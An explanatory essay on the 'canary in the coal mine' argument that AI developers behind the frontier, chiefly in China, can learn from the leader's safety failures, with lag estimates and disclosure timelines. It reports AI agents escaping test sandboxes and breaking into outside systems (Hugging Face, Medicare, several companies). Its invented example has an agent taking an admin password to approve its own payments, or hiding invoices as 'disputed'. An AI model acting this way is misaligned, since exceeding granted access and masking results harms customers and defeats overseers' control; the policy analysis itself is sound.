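# The "canary in the coal mine" argument: can AI developers who are behind learn from the leader's safety failures?

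## What does the argument claim, and what must be true for it to hold?

According to the "canary in the coal mine" argument, a country or company that is behind in developing frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI systems of the day, has a safety advantage over the leader. The leader meets each new danger first, so the one behind can learn from what goes wrong and protect itself before its own systems are capable enough to fail in the same way.

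People make the argument mostly about China and the United States. Its premise is that staff at American labs "may see more dangerous things", as the researcher Zilan Qian puts it in Mint's *China also thinks AI could kill us* (2026). The same premise can lead to very different advice. Huawei chairman Eric Xu, quoted in Thorbecke's *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?*, thinks Chinese developers may need to speed up so that they can feel the risks too.

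Here, the leader is the developer or country with the most capable AI systems at a given time, and a follower is any developer or country behind it. The lag is the calendar time between the leader reaching a level of capability and the follower reaching it. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* puts the best Chinese models about six and a half months behind the best American ones, based on dozens of AI tests.

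These positions shift. The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026) reports that the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis ranked Kimi K3, a model from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, third in the world in July 2026 and ninth by mid-September. The lag also varies by ability, which a single figure doesn't show. Gradient Flow's *China's AI Strengths Are Real. So Are the Structural Drags Behind Them* rates Chinese models as competitive overall but far behind in tools that write software.

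A safety failure is an event in which an AI system does harm, or acts outside what its developer authorised. Near misses count.

### Canaries in mines

In 1896 an explosion at the Tylorstown colliery in Wales killed 57 men and boys. The British Home Office commissioned John Scott Haldane, a physiologist at Oxford, to investigate this and other mining disasters, and he found that most of the dead had survived the blast. Their blood was bright red, a sign of carbon monoxide poisoning. Carbon monoxide binds to haemoglobin with about 200 times the affinity of oxygen (Raina and Mani, 2026, *The Haldane apparatus*), and blood full of it cannot carry oxygen. The gas has no colour or smell. Miners had long tested the air by watching a flame, but a lamp keeps burning in lethal concentrations of carbon monoxide. Some miners continued to trust the flame, and the US Bureau of Mines corrected this mistake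 in *Gases found in coal mines*.

Haldane proposed carrying an animal that the gas would affect before it affected people. He recommended birds or mice, according to Smithsonian magazine's *What Happened to the Canary in the Coal Mine?*. Mice were in use by 1898, when *Progress in State Medicine* reported that Haldane's "mouse test" had been of great service to explorers who entered the Snaefell mine after a disaster that killed 19 men out of a party of 30. In 1914 the Bureau of Mines compared how quickly and visibly small animals reacted. Canaries did best, white mice were close behind and rabbits came last, according to CIM Magazine's *Who brought the canary into the coal mine*.

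The canary collapsed before the miners because of how it breathes. A small flying animal needs a lot of oxygen for its size, and a canary has extra air sacs that supply it with air when it breathes out as well as when it breathes in. Any poison in the air therefore spreads through its body faster.

Much of the official advice on canaries was meant for rescue parties, who entered a mine after an explosion or fire and already expected gas, rather than for the ordinary miners of the popular picture. By January 1911 the Home Office had ordered every British colliery to keep small birds near the pit-top for these parties, according to a trade journal quoted in *Canary in a Coal Mine*, from Not Your Grandfather's Mining. Britain was among the last countries to stop using the birds. The government announced in December 1986 that electronic detectors would replace them, according to Nautilus's *When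 Canaries Actually Worked in Coal Mines*, and the 200 or so still in British pits were removed the following year.

Using canaries in coal mines worked because the bird breathed the same air as the men, it reacted before they did, someone watched it, and the men then had time to walk out or put on breathing apparatus. That time mattered because a man cannot feel the gas poisoning him. The Colliery Guardian (1913) describes a test in which a man spent 20 minutes in poisoned air, left with little discomfort, and became very sick an hour later.

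The canary was also a less reliable instrument than the metaphor suggests. *RI 2207 Tests of Carbon Monoxide Detector In Mines* (Harrington and Dyer, 1921) reports that men doing hard work are quickly and seriously affected by anything over 0.10 per cent carbon monoxide, while canaries quickly show distress at 0.15 per cent. On those figures, a miner could be seriously affected while the bird beside him still looked well. Cold air made canaries less reliable, since they tend to sit still in it. *The Response of Japanese Waltzing Mice and Canaries to Carbon Monoxide* explains that handlers tried to keep the birds moving, which widened the interval between the effect on the bird and the effect on the man.

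The argument also assumes that the leader's safety failure would not itself be a catastrophe for the developers who are meant to learn from it. A canary's death warned miners of danger without adding to it.

### Five conditions

A canary breathed the same gas as the miners at the same time, and it warned them early because its body was more sensitive. An AI leader is no more sensitive than its followers and can warn them only because it reaches the danger first, so the warning depends on how far behind they are. Unlike a canary, a company can also often control whether others see its failure.

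With that difference in mind, the requirements of the mine become five conditions:

1. The leader's failures become known in time, while enough of the lag remains for the follower to do something about them.
2. What the follower sees is strong evidence. A failure has to reveal its cause, and an absence of failures has to mean that the system is safe, rather than lucky or badly monitored.
3. The follower is on the same path, so that its own systems will come to the same capabilities and the same dangers in the same order.
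4. The follower acts on what it has learnt, even when acting costs money or delays a product.
5. The first serious failure spares the follower.

People often assume that developers who are behind will follow the same path as the leader. 80,000 Hours, for example, tells readers to expect whatever worries them about the most powerful American AI today to come from China about six months later. That may well be right for general ability, but it is a bigger assumption for a particular kind of failure.

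One feature of current AI that affects how easily the conditions can be met is distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs so that it acquires some of the other's abilities. The Korea Times reports that in September 2026 three US agencies, including the FBI, accused Chinese developers of distilling advanced US models on an aggressive scale. A follower that catches up by distillation has less time to learn from the leader's mistakes.

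Many Chinese developers also release open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. After reading about a leader's accident, a developer can fix its next version, but it cannot recall copies already downloaded, so an open-weight follower has to act before release to act in time.

The fifth condition depends on how far a failure can spread. An agent is an AI system that plans and carries out tasks with tools and little supervision. A chatbot's mistake usually has no effect until a person acts on it, but an agent may have acted on somebody else's computers before anyone reads its output. In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) give the example of a recall of more than 8,000 Volkswagens over a possible brake fault, which endangered pedestrians and other drivers as well as the cars' buyers. They expect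 companies to spend too little on preventing harm of this kind because outsiders bear much of it. When a leading AI developer's system fails, those outsiders include the developers who are behind.

Recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the work that produces better AI systems, could in theory give followers more time to learn from the leader's failures. Askell and colleagues note that if development became extremely rapid, the gaps between companies would probably grow. But Chan (2026), in *China is scared of AI*, describes the fear that recursive self-improvement could accelerate progress until humans no longer control the process. If that happened to the leader, the damage would probably extend beyond the leader.

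### An invented example

Suppose there are two companies, Alder and Birch. In January Alder finishes an agent that can run a firm's accounts and make payments. Birch will have an equally able agent at the start of September, so the lag is eight months.

In March a customer tells Alder's agent to clear a backlog of invoices. The agent finds an administrator's password in a log file, uses it to approve its own payments, and sends £40,000 to the wrong suppliers. Alder publishes a full account in April. Birch's engineers reproduce the behaviour by the end of June, and by the end of July they have removed passwords from the logs and limited what the agent can approve. Birch launches in September and never has the accident. All five conditions held: Birch learned of the accident in time, the report identified the real cause, Birch's agent had the same weakness, Birch fixed it, and none of the lost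 money was Birch's.

Now suppose Alder is about to sell shares to the public, compensates the customer quietly, and says nothing until November. Birch's agent searches for passwords in September, before Alder has disclosed anything.

Alder might instead publish in April but misread its own accident, blaming the stray password when the agent would have bypassed any obstacle to clearing its queue of invoices. Birch would then clean up its logs and be hardly any safer. A period without visible failures can also mislead. If the flaw has a one-in-ten chance of causing a visible failure in any given month, independently of the other months, the chance of eight months without one is 0.9⁸, or about 43 per cent. Birch could therefore watch a flawed system for the entire eight-month lag, see no failures, and reasonably but wrongly conclude that it was sound.

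The third condition fails if Birch has trained its agent by another method and the agent has a different fault from Alder's. For example, Birch's agent might never touch a password but learn to mark unpaid invoices as "disputed", which makes the backlog disappear from the figures. Alder's report would then be prompt and accurate but describe a problem that Birch does not have.

Or Birch understands the report, and its engineers ask for ten more weeks to fix the agent. But the sales department has promised the agent to a bank for September, so Birch ships it without the fix.

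In the last variation, the agent's payments in March jam a clearing system that Birch's customers also use. Alder's report in April may be completely candid, but by then the failure has already harmed Birch.

Some of these breakdowns are worse than others. If Alder hides the accident, or Birch ignores it, Birch is about as well off as it would have been with no leader to watch. If Birch has cut its own testing because of the eight quiet months, it is worse off than it would have been with no leader. If the first accident affects Birch directly, being behind has not protected it from that accident.

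### Three claims of rising strength

The weakest version of the argument is that followers receive some warnings. This requires that some of the leader's failures become known in time and that the follower share some of the leader's dangers. The evidence need not be strong, and nobody has to act on it. These conditions are modest, and it is plausible that latecomers learn from pioneers. Askell and colleagues list several advantages of entering a market late, including free-riding on the front-runner's research and acting on more information. Their list is about commercial success, though, and a company can profit from copying a rival's product without learning anything about the rival's accidents.

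A much stronger version is that followers are therefore safer than leaders. This requires all five conditions to hold for the worst failures as well as the ordinary ones. It also requires comparing what followers and leaders learn, and the leader learns from its own accidents too, usually sooner and in more detail than anyone outside. After Alder's accident in March, both companies can fix the flaw. Birch's real gain is that it did not bear the first £40,000 cost, but a follower with poor precautions could easily lose more through them than it saves by watching.

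The strongest version advises governments to accept second place or to spend less on their own safety research. All five conditions must hold for this version too, and a government must also judge that the added safety is worth more than the trade or military power it would lose by being second. Askell and colleagues point out that AI development may be a continuing effort to stay ahead, with no endpoint. If so, a state that settles for second place would have to make this decision again for each new capability, and the five conditions would have to hold each time.

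Spending less on safety research would also weaken the second and fourth conditions, on which the case for spending less depends. Birch's engineers needed three months to reproduce Alder's accident and guard against it. Without those engineers, Birch would have had a report that nobody there could use. Accepting second place does not have this problem, at least for one country, but it could not work as advice to everyone because someone has to go first.

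### The other use of "canary"

Writers also call AI incidents "canaries" to mean a warning to everyone, which is a different claim. For example, Advisor Perspectives' *The Canary in the AI Coal Mine* (2026) is a column about a July 2026 incident at OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT. Its researchers were testing the hacking abilities of two models with many of the usual safeguards switched off. The tests ran in a sandbox, a closed environment that was supposed to have no access to the open internet. The models got out through a previously unknown flaw in another company's software, and the incident ended in a breach at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models.

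In the text that Business Standard printed, the columnist, a Harvard economist, calls the breach a warning to policymakers in Washington and Beijing, and says that winning the race will matter little if it creates "hazards that no country can contain". He does not conclude that China is lucky to be behind. For the breach to be a good warning, it has to be public and reveal a danger that other developers share. The argument does not require the first serious failure to spare the follower, and the economist calls for international cooperation because he fears that such a failure would harm the follower too.

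## Who applies it to the United States and China, and what do they conclude?

The argument has no known originator. Economists use the term "late-mover advantage" (后发优势 in Chinese) to mean that a country that develops late can adopt machines and methods that others paid to invent. Commentators on AI use a related term, "fast follower", but two early discussions that use it are about keeping up and include nothing about learning from accidents.

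*Gwern on creating your own AI race and China's fast follower*, a thread on the Effective Altruism Forum, discusses what a podcaster named Hsu heard from investors and technologists in Beijing in 2024. Hsu reported "quiet confidence" that China would train the AI it needed, make its own chips and not fall far behind. A participant in the thread complains that the writer Gwern had passed on a "lossy" version of Hsu's account. The passage the participant quotes from Hsu doesn't contain the words "fast follower".

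Scott Alexander set out the strategy at more length in 2025, in Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*. He divides the competition into computing power, models and applications. By his figures, the United States has about ten times China's computing power, which gives American models a lead of one to two years. He says China expects to need ten years to catch up in chips. Until then, it plans to accept weaker models, keep them within a year or two of America's by smuggling chips and stealing techniques, and try to win on applications. Chinese AI would be running factories, drones and humanoid robots, while the better American models would be answering questions from data centres.

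Safety plays no part in this plan. Alexander infers from it that the Chinese don't believe in superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, since a country that did would worry about a rival getting there a year or two sooner. He makes an exception for Liang Wenfeng, who runs the Chinese developer DeepSeek. Alexander's evidence is mostly private conversations. The canary argument requires a follower with nearly the opposite beliefs, one that expects the leader to run into serious danger and is glad not to be first.

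He also estimates that the American safety rules under discussion would add 1 or 2 per cent to the cost of training a model, which would reduce a leader's tenfold advantage in model size to about 9.8-fold. If he is right, a large lead gives a developer room to be careful, which counts against the view that whoever is behind has the advantage in safety.

Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute for International Economics comes much closer to the canary argument. He was one of a dozen experts Thompson (2026) consulted for *How China Thinks About AI*. Chorzempa says that Chinese labs see themselves as fast followers who can "piggyback" on the hard work Americans are doing on security and alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the goals their developers intend). This is his account of the labs' view, and he calls himself an outlier in how seriously he thinks they take the pursuit of artificial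 general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do most of what people can.

Piggybacking on a solution is different from learning from a failure, though. A Chinese developer can read about the Hugging Face breach and tighten its own sandbox even if OpenAI has found no lasting fix. It can piggyback only if American developers have solved the problem and published the solution in a form that works on Chinese models.

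The argument for waiting also has a financial version. Di, in *China's AI Strategy*, expects the American "AI bubble" to burst and thinks China's AI industry is more resilient. The editor introducing his essay calls the American pursuit of superintelligence a costly and risky bet, and contrasts it with the Chinese leadership's preference for putting AI to specific uses. Somebody who follows for this reason is waiting for the leader to lose money, which could happen without any AI system doing anything dangerous.

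### Eric Xu's case for speeding up

In September 2026 the loudest warnings came from people at the leading companies. *Two missing pieces in the AI safety discussion* (Smith, 2026) recounts that Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, resigned and accused Anthropic and OpenAI of racing towards self-improving superintelligence. A few days later Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower development, and Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk supported him.

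Eric Xu, Huawei's rotating chairman, discussed AI risk with reporters on 17 September at the company's annual conference in Shanghai. According to The Standard, he said that American developers have so much computing power that maybe only they know how advanced their models are, so they may perceive a type of risk that Chinese developers cannot. Chinese developers may therefore need to speed up until they can feel the risks too, though he also wants a balance between driving development and managing risk. In this account, he qualifies nearly every step with "maybe". *'Speed up their pace'* (Stan, 2026) describes a blunter version in the New York Post, in which Xu says that Chinese researchers must go faster.

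Huawei would benefit from faster AI development because it is China's main domestic supplier of the computing equipment needed to train advanced AI. But Xu also said that Huawei couldn't make enough of this equipment to meet existing demand, so it wasn't short of customers. He could also be right about AI risk even though his company has an interest in the matter.

His argument makes some sense. Engineers who have never seen a model break out of a sandbox can't test their safeguards on one that does. When a company publishes an account of an accident, it leaves out whatever it prefers to keep private. People also tend to be more careful about dangers they have experienced themselves.

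Xu and the canary argument both start from the idea that the leader meets danger first, but Xu's first step is an objection to the canary argument. If only the Americans know what their models can do, followers cannot learn by watching, and being behind does not make them safer. If followers can learn that way, they don't need to speed up to find out about the risk. Some dangers are probably easy to learn about from a distance and others only from experience, but to defend his argument on that basis, Xu would have to say which dangers require experience, and he didn't.

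Developers can learn of a danger without experiencing it themselves, as miners did with carbon monoxide, and Chinese officials have clearly learnt something from American accidents. Chinese state media covered the Hugging Face breach widely, according to Chan. CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* reports that on 1 September, more than two weeks before Xu spoke, Wang Lihong of China's cyberspace regulator called for particular vigilance over frontier models that get round sandboxes and attack real systems outside them. Zheng Youde (郑友德, 2026), in *防范AI“失控”，中美如何合作*, a commentary on how the two countries might cooperate, says that such incidents are turning "loss of control" from an abstract worry into a concrete problem that people can observe and test. In the week of Xu's remarks, OpenAI promised to regularly disclose unexpected or unauthorised behaviour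 by its models. If it keeps the promise, the Americans' knowledge will be less private than Xu supposes.

Chinese models are also probably strong enough to show this kind of behaviour. CNA reports that in August Moonshot's model Kimi K3 bypassed a testing sandbox of the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates advanced models. Thorbecke, citing the American firm Frontier Security, writes that Kimi K3 exploited a loophole in a sandbox during cybersecurity testing. She also cites a DeepSeek paper, co-authored by Liang, which warns that agents' behaviour can be "untrustworthy". If outside testers can find dangerous behaviour in an existing Chinese model, Chinese developers can get much of the experience Xu wants by testing their present models harder, which would be cheaper than building stronger ones.

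Zilan Qian's full comment about what American labs may see suggests the same thing, although Stan presents it as agreement with Xu's premise. Qian, of the Oxford China Policy Lab, told the Wall Street Journal that AI progress is faster and nearer the frontier in the United States. In the text that Mint carried, she adds that Chinese researchers don't have the same culture of evaluating AI's effects on society. If Chinese labs see fewer dangers partly because they look less hard, more powerful models won't fix that. Qian also doesn't say in that report that China should speed up.

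Speeding up also shrinks the gap that lets a trailing developer learn from the leader's failures. A developer that caught up completely would feel all the risks, as Xu wishes, but would get no warning of them.

His case still holds on one practical point about safeguards. Developers can't learn from reports whether their own sandbox will hold; they have to test it on a model capable of escaping from a bad one. But even for this, a follower may not need a model as capable as the leader's. After American AI agents breached Hugging Face, the company investigated with the help of GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Z.AI. It used GLM-5.2 because the more tightly restricted American models were less useful for the work, according to CNA.

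### Somebody else's danger

Others accept that the Americans are closer to the danger and conclude that China need not worry about it yet. The Wall Street Journal found that the apocalypse feels like a first-world problem to some engineers at China's top labs. Researchers there say they trail American labs by months or more, and an existential threat seems remote to some of them.

Chan, a China specialist at the Brookings Institution in Washington, gives a reason for this attitude. Chinese companies are also working on recursive self-improvement, but they have limited computing power and are progressing more slowly, so they believe that "takeoff", the moment when self-improvement begins to accelerate out of control, is technologically a long way off. Policymakers seem to share this view and have focused on supply chains and getting AI used across the economy. Chan asks why they would agree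 to slow down if they don't think a crisis is near. In written testimony to a committee of the US House of Representatives that April, Chan (2026) had already said that Chinese policymakers were not aiming for AGI.

Chan reports these beliefs but does not share the comfort people take from them. He thinks Chinese models are nearly as powerful as American ones and likely to pose many of the same risks.

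Being a few months behind is not a reason to think the danger is remote. A developer that stays a few months behind will reach any given danger only months after the leader. It can think the danger remote only if it thinks the same is true for the Americans, or if it expects to fall much further behind. Some of the engineers may believe that American fears are overblown, and they could be right, but that has little to do with who is ahead. Expecting to fall further behind fits better with what Chan says about computing power. In that case, though, takeoff would happen in America first, and China would have to live with the consequences of something it had no part in controlling.

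Tang Jie, a co-founder of Z.AI, told employees in July that the company would concentrate for two years on systems that can improve themselves, in an effort called the "Touch High Project". He also promised investment in "extreme safety governance", including billions of dollars to understand how AI makes decisions, according to Mint. A company that planned only to rely on American safety work would have no reason to spend that much. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026), a survey of Chinese opinion posted on the forum LessWrong in November, reports that Z.AI wants its next model to be "fully self-training". jacquesthibs has the impression that Chinese AI companies now take AGI seriously but not yet superintelligence. Alexander's description of the Chinese as unbelievers is therefore out of date, at least for the companies.

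In April 2026, Anthropic announced Mythos, a model that can find security flaws in software automatically. Beijing was alarmed and pushed Chinese companies to match the technology, and in August Z.AI said that it had. The leader's warning was clear and timely, and China took it seriously, but a government that fears an attack has obvious reasons to want the same capability. A follower can therefore learn of a danger from the leader and respond by developing the dangerous technology itself.

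### How Beijing read the American calls to slow down

Chinese state newspapers and the foreign ministry treated the appeal from Amodei and the others mainly as a move in the competition. China Daily called it a "coordinated play" to preserve American dominance, and compared the proposed arrangement to a club that had written its membership rules before announcing the guest list. Global Times saw a "Cold War playbook" aimed at China. Foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would disrupt AI governance and serve nobody's interests. CNA quotes all three.

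Amodei wrote that a Chinese lead in AI would "pose grave danger" for the world, and he wanted the United States to keep its export curbs on chips. A Global Times article, *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance* (Chen, 2026), adds that Amodei wanted democracies to slow down only as far as they could while keeping their lead over China. So the Chinese were hearing about AI's dangers from people who also wanted China to stay behind.

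Unlike a canary, the leader in AI often has something to gain when others heed its warning, and its followers know this. Zheng states this suspicion more carefully than the newspapers did. He finds it very odd that the American companies issue these warnings while they continue to develop and release stronger models. He says this doesn't prove that they are deliberately spreading panic, but they may still be using talk of safety to strengthen their competitive position. He also argues that a few breaches under special test conditions do not show that AI in general is out of control, and cannot justify a halt to all research. He treats the facts of an incident, the risk that it will happen again, and the choice of policy as separate matters, so a reader can accept OpenAI's account of what its agents did and still reject Amodei's advice.

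None of these official replies claims that China is safer for being behind. Global Times came close to saying the reverse when it argued that shutting China out of AI innovation would raise the world's costs of trial and error and the risk of losing control. Chen lists recent disclosures from the American companies, including four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during tests. The article concludes that even the winner of an AI race cannot escape the risks, so the leading powers should cooperate. China's state security minister, Chen Yixin, went further and wrote that two of the leader's models, Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber, could pose serious risks to China's critical infrastructure.

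The misunderstanding arises partly because the two countries are arguing about different things, so they can draw different lessons from the same accident. Lee (2026), in *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?*, says that Americans weigh safety against speed, asking how fast capabilities should grow compared with the ability to test them. In China, the main tension is between speed and control, above all the Communist Party's control over information and social order. On this account, a rogue agent in California is relevant to only a small part of what Chinese officials mean by safety. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment makes a related point in Thompson's survey. He says that Americans fit every incident into a story about whether AGI is close, whereas China's leaders look at new evidence without that conclusion in mind.

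Lee notes that when Xi Jinping visited Washington in late September, neither side agreed to slow anything down. Thompson often hears Americans say that their country can't slow down because China won't. Chinese companies are hurrying because they are behind.

### People who reject the argument

Li Yan (李豔), who heads the institute for technology and cybersecurity at the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, accepts that whoever is in front meets new risks first. Her essay on why China and the United States need safety red lines, *中美AI博弈｜從斷鏈走向智能向善 為何需建立安全紅線？*, applies this to both countries because she considers them level at the front. In her view, China therefore has no leader to watch. She adds that any serious accident would harm all of humanity, so a single country has almost no room for trial and error. Even someone who thinks she overrates China's position could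 accept this second point, and it is enough to defeat the idea that China can safely let America make the mistakes.

The Harvard economist who called the Hugging Face breach a canary for everyone argues, in the text Business Standard printed, that if China can eventually copy or steal every major American breakthrough, a permanent race to build ever more powerful AI is a recipe for disaster. On this view, fast following makes everyone less safe because it gives the leader a reason never to stop. The economist Noah Smith thinks someone needs to make China "properly scared", which implies that the American accidents had not done this on their own.

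Signs of greater alarm came two months later, in November, when an article in *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, warned that in an "intelligence explosion" AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival. According to jacquesthibs, Sheehan calls this the strongest language on the subject in such an authoritative outlet. The article doesn't call for slowing down, though, and some readers may take it as the journal's own view. Its warning is a further difficulty for Xu, since the Party's theorists could evidently describe the danger without waiting for a Chinese model to demonstrate it, but describing a danger is much easier than engineering against it.

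Thorbecke rejects Xu's conclusion. She argues that acceleration is the wrong response for both the United States and China, and that Chinese systems will sooner or later behave in troubling ways, given that China has nearly 1,000 large language models and is investing heavily in agents. By December, Thorbecke (2026) was writing in *The AI arms race has a new front* that China's AI industry was finding it harder to treat safety as a minor concern. She wants companies and researchers to exchange information about risks directly. Trump and Xi agreed on a channel for reporting AI incidents, but such a channel is useful only after something has gone wrong, and she recalls that Beijing declined the Pentagon's call during the 2023 spy-balloon crisis.

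## Can a follower see the leader's failures in time to use them?

To use the leader's accident, a follower has to hear of it, find the cause and repair its own system before that system can fail in the same way. All of this has to happen within the follower's lag behind the leader. Estimates of the lag published in 2026 range from almost nothing to a year, and much of the disagreement comes from how people measure it.

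### How long is the lag?

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, found that the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by four months on average between January and May 2026. The leading open-weight models then came from Chinese companies such as Moonshot and Z.AI, so the figure is also a reasonable estimate of how far behind China was.

Epoch combines the results of many tests into a single score. For each day of the period, it took the best open-weight model then available and found the last date on which the world's best model was not significantly better. It counted the time since that date as the day's gap, then averaged the daily gaps.

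The "not significantly better" standard favours the follower. Because the scores are uncertain, Epoch recalculated them many times from random samples of the test results. It treated an open-weight model as having caught up if it scored higher in at least 5 per cent of the recalculations. When Epoch required the open-weight model's central score to be higher, the lag grew to six months. The choice of rule matters for models such as Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, released in April 2026. Its score of 151.6 falls between those of two American models from August and November 2025, but its uncertainty range of about 148 to 159 includes the scores of nearly every American model released since.

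The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) measures hacking ability, which is closer to the failures that caused alarm in 2026. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July, puts the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. The four-month figure comes from 70 separate tasks, ranging from some a data analyst could do to others that require deep knowledge of cybersecurity. Z.AI's GLM-5.2, released in June, did about as well on them as the best models from four months earlier. The seven-month figure comes from simulated company networks, where a model must plan and carry out a long attack by itself. On a network with 32 steps, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got as far as a Claude model released almost seven months earlier.

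AISI considers the network results weaker evidence, because it has fewer networks than tasks. It also warns that the figures apply only to hacking. Two American models made unusually large jumps in April, and AISI does not predict that open-weight models will repeat those jumps on the same schedule.

AISI's American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested GLM-5.2 in the same month. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that the model was level overall with an American model from December 2025, a lag of six months, and level on hacking with one from February 2026, a lag of four. Z.ai had claimed that GLM-5.2 was between Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 at coding. Opus 4.7 came out in April, so if Z.ai was right, the lag in coding was two months at most. But on CAISI's own private programming test, GLM-5.2 did significantly worse than the older Opus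 4.6.

Private tests are useful because developers can tune their models to public ones, and Epoch thinks the makers of open-weight models plausibly do this more. A LessWrong post, *How far behind are open models*, compares the two kinds of test and concludes that public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two, so a four-month gap would really be nearly eight months. But the post also gives a reason to doubt the private results, which is that testers often run open-weight models through outside hosting services that may degrade the models' performance.

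Claims that China has drawn level usually rest on the gap in test scores, which is a poor measure of how far behind its models are in time. In October Bloomberg Intelligence put the best Chinese models only 3 per cent behind their American rivals, according to The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026). DeepSeek had scored 81.1 on a general test called LiveBench, and Anthropic's best model 83.4. When most models score near the top of a test, even a large difference in ability makes little difference to their scores. In CAISI's results, GLM-5.2 got 98.6 per cent and Anthropic's Mythos Preview 99.5 on one set of school mathematics competition problems, but they got 41.7 and 80.1 on the private programming test.

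A single strong release can mislead in the same way. In July, Axios covered Moonshot's Kimi K3 under the headline *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026), after the model had beaten the top American models at one kind of coding. But the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) placed it significantly below the newest of those models on hacking.

The lag seems to have grown since the summer. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a finding from 16 October that Z.AI's next model, GLM-5.3, was six to seven months behind on hacking. In late November, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* suggested the overall gap could reach nine months, because the United States had tightened its rules on renting advanced chips to Chinese companies through data centres elsewhere in Asia and American developers had made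 distillation harder. Both measures are meant to hold Chinese developers back, but they also give those developers more time to learn from American accidents.

### Models that outsiders have not used

Nearly all of these figures compare release dates. A developer has a model for some time before releasing it, and it can fail during that time. Epoch notes that the leading closed developers don't always release their most capable models, for safety or commercial reasons, so its estimate probably understates the lag.

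The true lag is the gap between releases, plus the time the leader held its model back before release, minus the time the follower held back its own. Suppose a follower releases an equally capable model four months after the leader. If the leader had used its model internally for three months before release and the follower for one, the true lag is six months.

The follower could also be closer to the leader than it looks. Alex Stamos, Facebook's former head of security, said in Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* that Chinese developers may well have very good models they have not shown anyone.

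Months of internal use before release help the follower less than they appear to, because the leader usually keeps a model's failures private until release. If the leader doesn't disclose an accident until release day, three months of internal use add three months to the follower's lag but also delay the news by three months, so the follower gains no extra time to learn from it.

### Usable warning time

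The usable warning time is what remains of the lag after all the necessary work:

usable warning time = lag − (time to disclose + time to diagnose + time to fix)

The time to disclose starts at the failure, so it includes any period before the leader noticed the failure. The formula also assumes that the leader's system fails on the day it becomes capable of failing. If the failure comes a month later, the follower loses that month as well.

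Four sets of incidents from 2026 show how long disclosure can take. In the best documented, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, OpenAI worked out on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible, and detailed technical reports followed on 26 August. On 18 June an AI system gained access to a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and the government heard about it on 10 September. A Google model intruded into outside systems during a test in May, and confirmation came in September. Anthropic disclosed on 30 July, as the Anadolu Agency reported at the time, that its models had broken into three organisations during badly configured tests, the earliest in April. It disclosed a fourth case in September.

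Suppose the lag is 120 days, roughly Epoch's four months, and the follower needs 30 days to diagnose the problem and 30 to fix it. This 60-day total is a fairly optimistic assumption, because the invented company Birch took three months even with competent engineers and a candid report to work from.

A follower with this lag would have a system capable of the Hugging Face attack by 8 November. It could read the technical reports on 26 August, know the cause by 25 September, and finish its repairs on 25 October, 14 days early. At Birch's pace, it would finish 16 days late. In the Medicare case, the follower would need to finish by 16 October. Even if it heard the news on the same day as the Australian government, it would finish on 9 November, 24 days late.

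| Incident | Days from failure to disclosure | Days left, 120-day lag | Days left, 210-day lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face (11 July to 26 August) | 46 | 14 | 104 |
| Medicare portal (18 June to 10 September) | 84 | −24 | 66 |
| Anthropic's earliest break-in (April to 30 July) | 91 to 120 | −31 to −60 | 59 to 30 |
| Google's test (May to September) | 93 to 152 | −33 to −92 | 57 to −2 |

The ranges allow for any day within a month when the exact date isn't known. A negative number means the warning came too late.

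A follower four months behind the leader would have received only the Hugging Face reports in time, while one seven months behind, the top of AISI's range, would have received nearly all the warnings in time. Whether the first condition of the canary argument holds therefore depends on a difference of about three months, and the published estimates of the lag disagree by more than that. If Tom's Hardware is right that the lag is nine months, every warning arrived with time to spare.

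A follower does not always need to wait for a full report. One that began work on 16 July, when it knew only that somebody had broken into Hugging Face, would have had 55 days left instead of 14. It could not yet have known that the attack came from another developer's test, so it might have repaired the wrong thing. After 20 July, a developer told only that test agents had escaped could at least have checked its own sandbox for ways to escape. When a failure has an obvious general remedy, a short notice within days can be more useful than a thorough report six weeks later.

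To apply lessons from the leader's failures to an open-weight model, a follower has to learn of them before it releases the weights. Moonshot, for example, planned to release Kimi K3's weights by 27 July, a month before the technical reports on Hugging Face appeared.

AISI also sees the lag as time to prepare, but for the people who defend computer networks. It is concerned that hacking abilities now confined to American models with safeguards will soon be available in open-weight models without them, and defenders have to act before then. A hospital or a bank should therefore be getting ready for a Chinese developer's next model during the same months in which that developer might learn from OpenAI's accident.

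### Similar failures before anyone spoke

In these cases the leading developers could not have warned one another. Anthropic's models had broken into an outside organisation by the end of April. Google's model did something similar in May, and OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July. By the first public disclosure, on 16 July, models from all three developers had intruded into real systems during tests. OpenAI's researchers therefore had no published account of Anthropic's or Google's experience to learn from when they set up their test.

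It would be hard to say which of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic is the leader. In Epoch's May figures, their strongest models are within about three points of one another, and the ranges of uncertainty overlap almost entirely. Companies this close are weeks apart at most, while the quickest detailed account of a failure took more than six weeks to appear.

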